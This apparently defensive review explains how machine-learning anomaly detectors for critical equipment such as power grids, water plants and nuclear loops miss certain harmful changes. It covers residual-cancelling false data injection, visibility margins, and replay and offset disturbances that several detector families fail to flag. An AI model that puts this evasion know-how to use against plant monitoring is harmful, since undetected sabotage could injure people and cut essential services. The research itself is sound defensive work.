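# Blind Spots in Machine-Learning Anomaly Detectors for Critical Equipment: How They Are Found, Used and Closed

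## How anomaly detectors watch critical equipment

An anomaly detector is a model, fitted to recordings of a machine's normal operation, that scores new readings by how far they depart from normal. Power companies, water utilities and chemical manufacturers use or test these detectors on critical equipment, meaning machinery whose undetected failure could injure people or interrupt an essential service. Detectors are attractive because they can give early warning of a fault. A slow leak or a worn bearing often disturbs the relation between several readings well before any single reading looks wrong, and a model fitted to that relation can raise an alarm then. But any detector measures some aspects of a plant and leaves out others, so it can have blind spots, which are kinds of harmful change that consistently leave its score low.

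### From the sensor to the control room

A plant runs on control loops, which are described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. A sensor measures a temperature, pressure or flow and sends the value to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the operators want, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes milliseconds in some loops and minutes in others. Operators monitor the process on screens and adjust the set points when they need to. The control centre houses the historian, a database of the plant's past sensor readings, and anomaly detectors usually learn from this data.

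The simplest automatic check is the limit alarm. An engineer sets the lowest and highest acceptable values for one reading, and the control system alerts the operator when the reading crosses either. Limit alarms are inexpensive and predictable, and they are themselves a layer of protection. But they tend to come late, because the limits have to allow for the plant's full range of normal operation. Jake Farber of Idaho National Laboratory told the US nuclear regulator in a slide presentation that alarm-based monitoring catches problems only near the point of failure, when little time remains to plan a repair. The slides are collected in Iyengar (2026), *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*.

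At the same meeting, the engineering firm Curtiss-Wright gave an example of what closer monitoring can detect. The oil temperature at one bearing had risen by about 20°F. The control system showed the oil pump as running, but the pump had tripped off shortly after starting without triggering an alarm. Staff started a second pump, and the temperature fell.

Learned detectors can run alongside limit alarms at several levels of a plant. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. Other models read the data that reach the supervisory screens and alert operators to early signs of trouble, while others use the historian's data to predict when equipment will need maintenance. CISA calls these uses "established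 and potential", and adoption is uneven. The Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona began developing an equipment anomaly detection platform with Curtiss-Wright in 2017, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The French utility EDF tested 29 methods on nuclear plant data, but none was in operational use when *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) was published.

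### Why the models learn from normal data

Plants rarely have many examples of faults from which a model could learn to detect them. EDF's data, for instance, cover the clogging of cooling-water filters by river debris, which can force a reactor to shut down automatically. Parrino and colleagues had hourly readings from April 1996 to June 2021, about 223,000 points in time, but these included only 20 clogging events that caused a shutdown, clustered in six periods.

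Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, attribute this kind of scarcity to the fact that defects are rare, labelling them takes skilled work, and new kinds keep turning up. Damaging equipment on purpose is wasteful and may not reproduce what happens naturally. They tested 14 detectors on synthetic data with two or ten features. Methods that use no fault labels did best when the training data held fewer than 20 faulty examples, and methods that learn from labelled faults improved sharply at around 30 to 50. Because the data were synthetic and had so few features, these figures are a rough guide at most, but EDF's 20 events in six clusters would sit near the bottom of that range. Kim and Zhang (2025), in *A Robust Anomaly Detection System for Nuclear Power Plants*, likewise attribute the popularity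 of anomaly detection in nuclear monitoring to limited and lopsided training data.

The other reason is the number of sensors. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *MLAD* (2018), a security vendor's account of its own detector, says a typical industrial system has tens of thousands of signals, updated about ten times a second. Physical laws and control logic tie these signals together in more ways than even an experienced engineer could list, so Kaspersky fitted a neural network to the correlations instead of writing rules for them. In its demonstration, on a simulated chemical plant with one false gas-flow reading, the detector raised an alarm three hours and eight minutes before the emergency shutdown system would have acted. The vendor chose this single scenario, which illustrates early warning but doesn't show how often to expect it.

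### From reading to alarm

A simple detector might compare two thermometers, A and B, placed a short way apart on one pipe. The same water passes both, so they should agree. An engineer collects normal readings and finds that A minus B averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2°C from instrument noise. The fitted model of normal operation is just "A equals B". For each new pair of readings, the detector uses B as its prediction of A and subtracts it from A. This difference between the actual reading and the prediction is called the residual, and its absolute value is the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, say 0.66°C, the detector raises an alarm.

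Industrial detectors work the same way, with more sensors. In the notation of *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a fitted model uses recent readings to produce an expected value ŷ for the actual reading y. The residual is r = y − ŷ, with one entry for each sensor. A scoring rule combines the residuals into a single number s, and the detector raises an alarm when s is greater than the threshold τ. The rule has to account for differences between instruments, since a 1°C error may be trivial on one and alarming on another. Shi and colleagues use a standard statistical distance that divides each deviation by how much that pattern of readings varies in normal operation, so a small departure in a steady reading counts for more than the same departure in a noisy one.

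Staff of the US nuclear regulator built a detector of this kind to learn what the technique can do, as described in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025). They ran a reactor simulator at full power for about four hours and recorded 46 quantities every second. They chose seven relevant to the recirculation pumps, including reactor power, pump flow and seal pressures. They cut the recording into short overlapping windows, trained a neural network to reproduce those windows, and used its average squared error as the anomaly score. The error rose when they simulated pump runaways and seal failures. They then tested a leaking heat exchanger tube, which was not in the original plan. Performance dropped because the seven inputs did not capture the leak well enough, and changing the threshold cannot make up for missing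 measurements.

Detectors differ mostly in how they arrive at the score, and a handful of families cover most of the field.

- Principal component analysis, in industrial use for decades, finds the few combinations of sensors that account for most normal variation, rebuilds each new reading from those combinations alone, and scores what is left over.
- An isolation forest splits the data at random, over and over. A reading that needs only a few splits to stand apart from the rest gets a high score.
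- Change-point detection scores how quickly readings are changing. The version in Blakely (2026), *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, combines the step from one reading to the next, the change in that step, and the recent variance.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes a stretch of readings through a narrow middle layer and tries to reconstruct them on the other side. Having trained only on normal data, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar patterns badly, and the reconstruction error is the score. The regulator's pump detector is one of these.
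- A forecasting network predicts the next readings from the latest ones and scores the prediction error, which is how Kaspersky's detector works.

Larger models do not always detect anomalies better than smaller ones. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) compared several models on simulated jet engines running to failure. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it gives a bad reading a higher score than a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A compact autoencoder scored 0.957 and an isolation forest 0.952. A much larger network, pre-trained on time series from many fields and used without further fitting, scored 0.731.

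### What a false alarm costs

Lowering the threshold on any of these detectors would catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. In the toy example, suppose thermometer A develops a fault and reads 0.6°C too high. If the noise follows a bell curve and the threshold is 0.66°C, the detector flags about 38% of the faulty readings, a share called the detection rate or recall. It also has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, the share of normal readings it flags because noise alone pushes the thermometers far enough apart. Lowering the threshold to 0.52°C raises the detection rate to about 66% and the false-alarm rate roughly tenfold, to about 1%.

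Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when a detector makes frequent decisions. Blakely considers a detector that decides once every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. Blakely therefore sets a false-alarm budget, the share of normal readings that operators accept being flagged, before measuring detection. Much of the literature reports only the AUC, which averages over every possible threshold, including many that no control-room operator would tolerate.

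Limits on control-room alarms are fairly well documented. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console in steady operation, and rates more than two as poor. The guidance warns that when a system does badly on such measures, operators stop believing the alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. A single detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds with a 5% false-alarm rate would use up that whole allowance. Wen and Chen set their thresholds at the 95th percentile of training scores, which flags 5% of the training data. That is a reasonable convention for comparing models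 but would be unworkable in a control room. Even at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, fifty such detectors feeding one console would produce 144 false alarms a day.

Alarm overload can contribute to serious accidents, as it did in the refinery explosion at Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a lightning strike upset the process, and alarms then came every two or three seconds for hours. Several operators failed to identify liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on. Machine-learning detectors also send their alarms to operators, and one supplier at the nuclear regulator's 2026 meeting listed "alert noise" among the industry's common problems.

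A false-alarm rate means little without the number of decisions it applies to. EDF's clogging data arrive hourly, so a 0.1% rate would give about nine false alarms a year. The plant averaged fewer than one clogging shutdown a year, so most alarms would be false. False alarms can come from harmless events as well as noise. Parrino and colleagues traced two recurring ones to scheduled shutdowns of one reactor, which the detectors correctly scored as unusual.

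Blakely counts detections per reading, so a detection rate of 38% does not mean that operators would miss 62% of faults. If the fault in the toy example lasts five minutes, it produces ten readings, and the chance that all ten stay below the higher threshold is under 1% if the noise is independent between readings. More readings help only if each has some chance of crossing the threshold, so they do not help when the fault leaves the score unchanged.

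A false-alarm budget set on old data may also fail to hold later. Using recordings from a test plant, Shi and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the normal training readings. When they applied those thresholds to normal readings from a later period, four of five detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of them. The fifth, which derives explicit process models from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. At one decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 80% would produce about 2,300 false alarms a day. The comparison does not identify the physical cause of the shift, but it shows that a false-alarm rate measured on training data is unreliable until it has been checked on newer data.

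### Faults and adversaries

Heat, pressure and age wear out a seal whether or not the leak would show in a detector's residual. Because random faults like this one occur regardless of what the detector can catch, its average detection rate indicates roughly what share of them the plant will miss. If it catches 95 out of 100 equally likely faults, the plant can expect to miss about one in twenty.

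A detector that catches 95% of faults offers no protection against an adversary who has learned which 5% it misses and can cause one of those. As Blakely puts it, "An adversary is not a fault." The same detectors often watch for both wear and sabotage, since a model of normal readings scores a deviation the same way whichever caused it. But a record of catching worn bearings is weak evidence that a detector will catch sabotage.

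Blakely's tests fall between the two cases. They use disturbances like those an attacker might design, in four grades of severity, with the milder grades confined to the range each instrument normally covers or could plausibly reach. Across eight disturbances, a simple limit alarm had a median detection rate of zero in the three milder grades and 11% in the most severe. However, none of the disturbances was tailored to a particular detector, and Blakely says that an adversary who could query the detector would be a stronger threat than anything measured.

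### The usual test processes

Nobody can sabotage a working power station for research, so most experiments use a small set of stand-ins.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down but fully working purification plant that makes about five gallons of water a minute. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports 41 staged attacks in the plant's 2015 recording. The recording covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks.

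WADI (Water Distribution) is a three-stage distribution network with data from 14 days of normal operation and two days of attacks. It is physically connected to SWaT and can take in its treated water, according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026). That paper lists 123 variables for WADI, while *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists 127, so WADI results from different papers may be based on slightly different inputs.

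Tennessee Eastman is a software simulation of a chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator and a stripping column. Engineers at the company of the same name released it in the 1990s. Blakely's study uses a version with 53 channels and also applies its disturbances to recordings from a real facility, a liquid-sodium test loop with 143 channels.

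## Why a detector is blind to some changes

A detector that scores residuals can raise an alarm only when a change in the readings alters its residual. Some combinations of changes cancel out when the detector computes the residual, and it misses those however large they are.

Suppose the two thermometers on one pipe, A and B, read 60.1°C and 60.0°C. The residual, A minus B, is 0.1°C, well under the threshold of 0.66°C. If A alone drifts up by 1°C, the residual becomes 1.1°C and the detector raises an alarm. If both readings rise by 20°C, the residual is still 0.1°C and the detector raises no alarm. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to flag the shifted readings would also flag the original ones.

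Any pair of changes in A and B can be split into a shared part, which is their average, and a difference. If A rises by 20.3°C and B by 19.7°C, the shared part is 20°C and the difference is 0.6°C. The detector responds to the difference as it would to a 0.6°C fault in A alone, and the shared 20°C has no effect. On a graph of A against B, normal readings lie close to the diagonal line where A equals B. The score depends only on the distance from that line, so a change parallel to the line doesn't affect the score.

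This becomes a blind spot when a change along the line can do harm. If a stuck heater warmed the water from 60°C to 80°C, both thermometers would read correctly and the detector would raise no alarm. It would also raise no alarm if an adversary added 20°C to both readings while the water stayed at 60°C. The detector checks whether the thermometers agree, not whether the water is at a safe temperature. A limit alarm set at 75°C would go off in both cases.

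### An error that fits the model

The best-known proof of this concerns power grids. A control centre can't measure every quantity it needs, so software estimates the state of the grid (chiefly the voltages at its junctions, called buses) from the available meter readings. Engineers call this state estimation. There are more meters than unknowns, so the software can partly check the readings against one another. It finds the state that best fits them all, calculates what each meter should show in that state, and subtracts this from the actual reading to get a residual. If the overall size of the residuals exceeds a threshold, the software flags some of the data as bad. The check predates machine learning, but it works the same way as a learned detector.

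Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that some errors always pass this check. Engineers already knew that several bad readings could interact and make a good meter look faulty, and they had developed ways to identify the bad readings. But all of those methods started from a large residual. Liu and colleagues considered false readings that differ from the true ones by exactly the amount that a change in the grid's state would produce. When the fitting step uses these readings, the estimated state changes and the expected readings change by the same amount as the false ones, so the residual stays the same and the false readings pass if the true ones would have.

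The thermometers are the smallest case of this theorem. The only unknown is the water temperature, and its best estimate is the average of the two readings. Adding 20°C to both readings raises the average by 20°C, so each reading is as far from the average as before.

With m meters and n unknowns, the residual can vary in only m − n independent ways. Liu and colleagues showed that an adversary who controls more than m − n meters can always make at least one invisible change. For the thermometers, m − n is 1, so an adversary must control both. In a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an adversary needs more than 800 meters to have this guarantee. But far fewer can be enough, because each meter depends on only a few nearby quantities. In simulation, 10 meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen unknown.

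These results assume that an adversary knows the grid's configuration and can alter meter readings before they reach the estimator, both of which the paper describes as hard to achieve. The experiments simulated five test grids using a simplified linear model of power flow. Clements and Davis had already interpreted the residual test geometrically in *Multiple Bad Data Detectability and Identifiability* (1986), as a way to sort out several bad readings at once. The 2009 paper was new in considering errors chosen on purpose.

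Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the argument to the full nonlinear equations of an alternating-current grid. Under these equations, the physically possible readings form a curved surface instead of a flat one. The residual still measures distance from the surface, so a change that keeps the readings on the surface goes unnoticed. Xiao and Weng stress that this limit comes from the surface, not from any particular algorithm. It applies equally to learned detectors that score distance from a surface inferred from data. Undetectable changes exist whether or not an adversary knows enough to find them.

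Some false readings pass the usual check but have too little noise to be real, like two thermometers that agree to a hundredth of a degree for a whole hour. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested three published methods in which a neural network replaces the real readings with synthetic ones. The simulated adversary had historical readings but no model of the grid. The networks reproduced the predictable part of the readings but lost much of the random meter noise, so the residuals were abnormally small. The usual check, which looks only for large residuals, caught at most 5% of these attacks. A check that also flagged unusually small residuals caught up to 99%, at a similar false-alarm rate. The study did not cover adversaries who adapt to the second check. That check would also miss the injected errors described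 by the 2009 theorem, because they leave the residual unchanged, including its noise.

### Why training does not remove blind directions

A learned detector infers the relations between sensors from normal data, and those relations determine which directions of change it cannot detect. This is explicit in principal component analysis. In *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction*, Dunia and Qin divide the space of possible readings into two perpendicular parts, one containing the main patterns and the other the residual. A change that lies wholly in the first part adds nothing to the reconstruction error.

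*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that for this method, and for autoencoders built only from linear layers, some readings arbitrarily far from all normal data have a reconstruction error of exactly zero. One of its examples for nonlinear networks is almost the thermometer case. Two variables are always equal in the training data, and a small network learns to reproduce points on the diagonal, including points far outside the range it was trained on. The network uses ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and block negative ones. Beyond the edge of the data, no further units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear model there. A network of this kind trained on water between 55°C and 65°C could reconstruct 80°C just as well.

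Training does not prevent this, because it penalises a network for reconstructing normal data badly but does not limit what else the network can reconstruct. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes a result called join blindness. A plant might normally run with either valve 1 or valve 2 partly open, but never both. A linear model that can reconstruct both of these patterns can also reconstruct any mixture of them, so it gives a low anomaly score when both valves are open. A nonlinear model can in principle learn the two patterns without the mixtures, but the training objective doesn't require it to. The experiments in both papers used mainly images and small synthetic datasets, so they show the mechanism but not how common it is in plant detectors.

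### Measuring how visible a harmful change is

Many changes move the residual only slightly, without cancelling exactly or triggering an alarm at once. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to grade these changes, intended to help defenders decide which sensors to audit first. Its setting has a detector and a task, meaning a second model whose output people act on, such as an estimate of a pump's condition. Harm is a shift of that output in the dangerous direction. The adversary can alter only a fixed set of sensors.

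The calculation starts from the detector's Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one part of the residual moves when one input changes slightly. For the thermometers, the table has a single row, +1 for A and −1 for B. The restricted Jacobian keeps only the inputs that the adversary can alter. If the adversary can alter only A, the table is just +1 and every change to A moves the residual. If the adversary can alter both, equal changes cancel, because 20 × 1 + 20 × (−1) = 0. The changes that a table like this turns into zero form its kernel. The kernel of the restricted Jacobian is the detector's exact blind spot for those sensors, at least for small changes. The blind spot is dangerous only if some change in it also shifts the task.

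The paper's main measure, the task-conditioned visibility margin, is the smallest movement in the detector's residual that must accompany one unit of harm. It equals the minimum of ‖J b‖ over all changes b that the adversary can make and that shift the task by one unit. Here J is the restricted Jacobian, and ‖J b‖ is the size of the resulting movement in the residual, measured against its normal noise.

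In the thermometer example, the noise in A minus B has a standard deviation of 0.2°C. If the task is to estimate the water temperature from the average of A and B, an adversary who controls both thermometers can shift the estimate by 1°C without changing the residual, so the margin is zero. If the task is to estimate the heat lost between the two points, which depends on A minus B, a 1°C error in that difference changes the residual by 1°C, or five standard deviations, so the margin is 5. The margins differ because the readings are used for different tasks, even though the detector and the compromised sensors are the same.

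Chebolu and colleagues illustrate weak visibility with two independent adjustments. One unit of the first moves the residual by 1, and one unit of the second moves it by a small amount ε. One task depends only on the first adjustment and another only on the second, and both tasks are equally sensitive. The margin, which is the residual movement per unit of harm, is therefore 1 for the first task and ε for the second. If ε is 0.01, the detector raises an alarm when the residual moves by 3, and everything stays linear, the first task can shift by 3 units before the alarm and the second by 300. Ranking the tasks by sensitivity alone would put them level. Neither adjustment is exactly invisible, but the second becomes an exact blind spot as ε shrinks to zero.

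### The hydraulic rig

Chebolu and colleagues applied the measure to public recordings from a laboratory hydraulic rig. The data cover 2,205 operating cycles on 17 channels, and five summary statistics per channel give 85 features. The four tasks are to estimate the condition of the cooler, the valve, the pump and the accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure). The detector is a form of principal component analysis that keeps the directions in which normal data vary least and scores movement along them. The simulated adversary could rescale each compromised channel and add a constant offset, so it had two controls per channel.

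When it kept eight directions, the detector had a false-alarm rate of 3.18% and flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. The researchers then paired sets of one to four channels with each task and checked whether an adversary controlling those channels could shift the task without changing the residual to first order. This was possible in 64.7% of the pairs.

The number of directions the detector kept explains part of the pattern. When it kept four or fewer, at least 98.9% of pairs were blind, because most sets had three or four channels and therefore six or eight controls. A residual with at most four parts cannot respond independently to that many controls. With eight directions, the residual has eight parts and could in principle respond independently to eight controls, so the remaining blindness must come from which directions the detector kept.

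When the detector scored all 85 directions, no pair was blind. Scoring every direction prevents exact cancellation, but some harmful changes can still be hard to detect. In the thermometer example, this is like adding the water temperature itself to the score. If the temperature normally swings by 10°C with demand, the threshold has to allow for that swing, so a harmful shift of 5°C in both readings would still go undetected.

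The same compromised sensors can also be far more dangerous for one task than for another. The researchers compared all four tasks using one temperature channel and one vibration channel. The harm column below gives the shift they obtained in a test, in standardised units.

| Task | Visibility margin | Harm obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooler | 0.000169 | 0.0008 |
| Pump | 0.00000231 | 0.0185 |
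| Valve | 0.000000573 | 0.0794 |
| Accumulator | 0.000000371 | 0.1301 |

The detector's weakest response to any change in these two channels does not depend on the task, so it is the same in every row. The margin varies by a factor of about 450, and the harm rises as the margin falls.

Two neural-network detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no exactly blind direction in any of 128 combinations of channels and task. GDN forecasts each sensor from others that it has learned are related, and TranAD reconstructs stretches of readings with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The result is unsurprising because both produce a residual for 17 channels at every second of a cycle, and the effects of a few controls would have to cancel in all of those residuals at once. But the margin, which is the evidence a change leaves per unit of harm, varied widely between combinations. On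 one split of the data it ranged from 0.0029 to 1,138 for GDN and from 0.010 to 3,112 for TranAD, so in both detectors the least visible combination left several hundred thousand times less evidence for the same harm than the most visible one.

In all four trained versions of each detector, lower margins went with a greater number of harmful changes that raised no alarm, given a fixed limit on the size of the manipulation. The rank correlations ranged from −0.68 to −0.23 for GDN and from −0.66 to −0.33 for TranAD, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. The margin is therefore informative for these detectors, but it is far from fully explaining which harmful changes go undetected.

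### Random faults and chosen ones

A detector can have both a detection rate of 82.8% and a blind rate of 64.7% because the two rates measure different things. In the thermometer example, suppose a tester adds an independent random error between −20°C and +20°C to each reading. Ignoring noise, the two errors fall within 0.66°C of each other only about 3% of the time, so the detector catches the change in about 97% of these tests. It still misses every change that shifts both readings equally. The changes it misses form a thin strip in the space of possible changes, so random tests rarely land there, but an adversary can aim for it.

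Testing more random errors would only give a more precise estimate of the 97%. We would learn even less about coordinated changes by corrupting one channel at a time, because this breaks the relation between sensors that the detector was fitted to check.

The two headline figures from the rig also cover different sets of channels, since the random tests altered one channel at a time and the audit allowed up to four. Chebolu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on the same sets of one or two channels, with the same limits on the size of the changes and full knowledge of both the detector and the task model. None of these sets had an exact blind spot. Random changes triggered an alarm in 95.9% of cases, a median over five splits of the data. Changes chosen to be as invisible as possible triggered an alarm in 36.5% of cases. Changes chosen for the most harm per unit of evidence did so in 49.2%,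 but they produced more than twice as many falsely reassuring results, in which the task model rated a component as healthier than it was. Depending on the split, these results occurred in 12% to 17% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the least visible changes. Changes designed using substitute models instead of the real ones kept much of their effect on the task.

### What a local measure cannot show

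The Jacobian describes how the residual responds to very small changes around one operating point, so "first-order blind" means only that the response starts out flat. Suppose a shared temperature shift raises a detector's residual by 0.002 times the square of the shift, with both measured in °C. A shift of 1°C raises it by 0.002°C, and a shift of 10°C by 0.2°C, still below the threshold of 0.66°C. At 20°C it rises by 0.8°C and the detector raises an alarm. The Jacobian at the starting point is zero, so it doesn't show where the blindness ends. Blindness can also extend beyond first order. Chebolu and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the residual stays exactly constant along a curved path near the operating point while the harm grows. The proof doesn't establish how far such a path extends.

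A low margin also doesn't mean that an undetected attack is possible. The adversary may not be able to make a large enough change, or the readings may already be close to the threshold. In the hydraulic study, the researchers calculated each margin at the average training cycle and then tested manipulations on individual cycles, some of which were far from that average. When they pooled all operating states and manipulations, the rank correlation between margin and harm was only −0.075. They therefore use the margin to choose what to test, and count a failure only after running the change through the complete detector and task model. The margin was much more accurate for very small effects. On a separate set of crop data, it differed from the best nonlinear result by a median of 5.1%.

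A high margin does not prove safety either, because a network can have blind regions disconnected from normal operation. Bouman and Heskes found one in an autoencoder trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They generated an image that resembled none of these digits, and the network reconstructed it with an error of 0.014, far below the lowest error on any training image, 8.47. An analysis that considers only small changes to a normal image would miss that region. Such regions appeared with some random training seeds and not others, and some vanished and came back from one pass through the data to the next. Retraining might therefore remove or create such a blind spot. It would not remove the thermometers' blind spot, because any detector that checks only whether the thermometers agree will have it.

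## What different kinds of detector fail to see

A detector that only compares two thermometers will miss any shift they share. Detectors that score something else have other blind spots, and the scoring rule is often enough to predict them before running a test.

### The length of the window

An early and clear example comes from computer security. Stide, developed at the University of New Mexico, looks for intrusions in a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another process. In training, it slides a fixed-length window along recordings of normal activity and stores every sequence of calls that appears. In use, it slides the same window along new activity and counts a mismatch whenever a sequence isn't in the store. It ignores how often a sequence occurred in training, so it treats one that occurred once as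 just as normal as one that occurred a million times.

In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) define a minimal foreign sequence as a series of calls that never occurs in the normal training data, although all of its shorter parts do. Stide can detect such a sequence only if its window is at least as long as the sequence. Suppose the training data contain "open, read, close" and "seek, read, write", and a compromised program calls "open, read, write". With a window of two, stide finds both "open, read" and "read, write" in the training data and raises no alarm. A window of three covers the whole sequence, so stide finds a mismatch.

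Tan and Maxion tested this on synthetic data. They trained stide on a million symbols, inserted foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into new data, and tried every window length from two to 15. Stide caught each sequence when the window was long enough and missed it otherwise. In the same tests, a second detector, which estimates how probable each event is given the ones just before it, caught every sequence at every window length. The inserted sequences were made of parts that were rare in training. The second detector responds to rare parts and stide does not, so the second detector might have done less well with common parts.

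The "6" in the title is the smallest window with which stide detected every intrusion in its developers' data, and nobody had known why it needed to be that large. Tan and Maxion traced the number to a single recording of one attack, which contained only one minimal foreign sequence: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. The ten other attack recordings they list for the same program all contained foreign sequences of two calls. Without that one recording, a window of two would have been enough, as another group had found on its own data. Tan and Maxion also point out that nobody had established whether the attack caused the six-call sequence or whether it was harmless behavior missing from the training data.

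The right window length can't be worked out from normal data, because foreign sequences don't occur there. Later processing doesn't help either. Stide adds up mismatches over a longer stretch of calls to smooth out noise, but if the window never produces a mismatch, the total is zero.

### Eleven detectors on two processes

Industrial detectors have more complicated rules than stide, so their misses are easier to see when many detectors are tested on the same disturbances. Blakely ran 11 industrial detectors from four families on recordings from the sodium test loop and on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, with false alarms capped at 0.1%.

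- The classical family consists of principal component analysis (PCA), an isolation forest, change-point detection and Hotelling's T², a measure of how far a set of readings lies from the normal average, given how the sensors usually vary together.
- The neural family is an autoencoder and a forecasting network.
- The dependency family is a Bayesian network, which models how likely each reading is given certain others, and a detector that checks whether the usual correlations between pairs of channels still hold.
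- The causal family is three algorithms that infer which channels drive which.

Blakely derived nine disturbances from an analysis of how control of the sodium loop could fail, and applied them to copies of normal recordings. Two need equipment the simulated plant doesn't have. Each detector trained only on undisturbed data from the process it was tested on. The table gives the share of disturbed readings flagged by the best detector in each family, at the second-mildest of the four severity grades. The first number is for the real plant and the second for the simulator. The table omits replay, where every entry would be zero.

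| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several thermocouples shifted together | 1.00 / – | 0.12 / – | 0.02 / – | 1.00 / – |
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 1.00 |
| Small, plausible set-point changes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 1.00 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
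| Linked channels moved consistently | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.83 |
| Sensors frozen at a fixed value | 1.00 / – | 0.10 / – | 0.02 / – | 0.00 / – |
| Sensor precision decaying | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 1.00 |
| Drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 1.00 |

This layout favours the classical family, which looks strongest, because its best detector is chosen from four and each other family's from only two. Blakely left out one causal detector because it produced too few distinct scores. The causal detectors and the Bayesian network were also given only 20 to 30 channels, to limit computation, so a zero from one of them may just mean that the disturbed instrument wasn't among those channels.

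The classical family caught linked channels moving together, even though the thermometer detector misses this kind of shared shift. One likely reason is that the family includes Hotelling's T², which scores movement along the normal pattern as well as departures from it. Another is that Blakely didn't tune the shifts to cancel in any detector's residual.

### Levels and rates of change

Individual detectors miss more than the results for their families suggest. Change-point detection scores how fast readings change and ignores their level. If a sensor reads 60.0, 60.1 and 59.9°C, the steps between readings are +0.1 and −0.2, and adding 20°C to all three readings leaves those steps unchanged. The detector can therefore pick up such an offset only from the jump when it begins.

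Blakely's results match this closely. The disturbance that moves linked channels applies a constant offset. On the plant, change-point detection had an AUC of 0.500 at all four severity grades, no better than guessing. On the simulator, its AUC stayed within 0.001 of that in the first three grades but fell to 0.445 in the most severe. The argument about offsets doesn't predict this drop, and Blakely doesn't explain it.

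Change-point detection gives a frozen sensor a lower anomaly score than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always carries some noise and a frozen one changes less. Its AUC was between 0.440 and 0.447, so it usually ranked a frozen reading as less suspicious than a healthy one. PCA, which compares levels, had an AUC of 1.0000 on the same disturbance. Change-point detection reached 1.000 on four other disturbances, so it isn't a weak detector in general.

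The autoencoder's AUC on frozen sensors was 0.965, but within the 0.1% budget, the best neural detector flagged only about 10% of frozen readings at the second-mildest grade. A tight budget puts the threshold at the very highest normal scores, and a detector can rank most disturbed readings above most normal ones while still placing few of them above that threshold.

Averages can also hide these gaps. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same facility, ranked change-point detection first of four detectors, with a mean AUC of 0.785 over 15 attack scenarios at five severities, but individual results across all the detectors ranged from 0.000 to 1.000. The change-point detector in that study also used a different rule, which included how far recent readings lay from their usual level. Two detectors with the same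 name can therefore have different blind spots, so an operator needs a product's scoring formula to know what it will miss.

### Replayed readings

No detector family caught replay on either process. Replay gives the detector earlier normal readings in place of current ones, so a detector that measures only how far readings depart from normal has little to detect.

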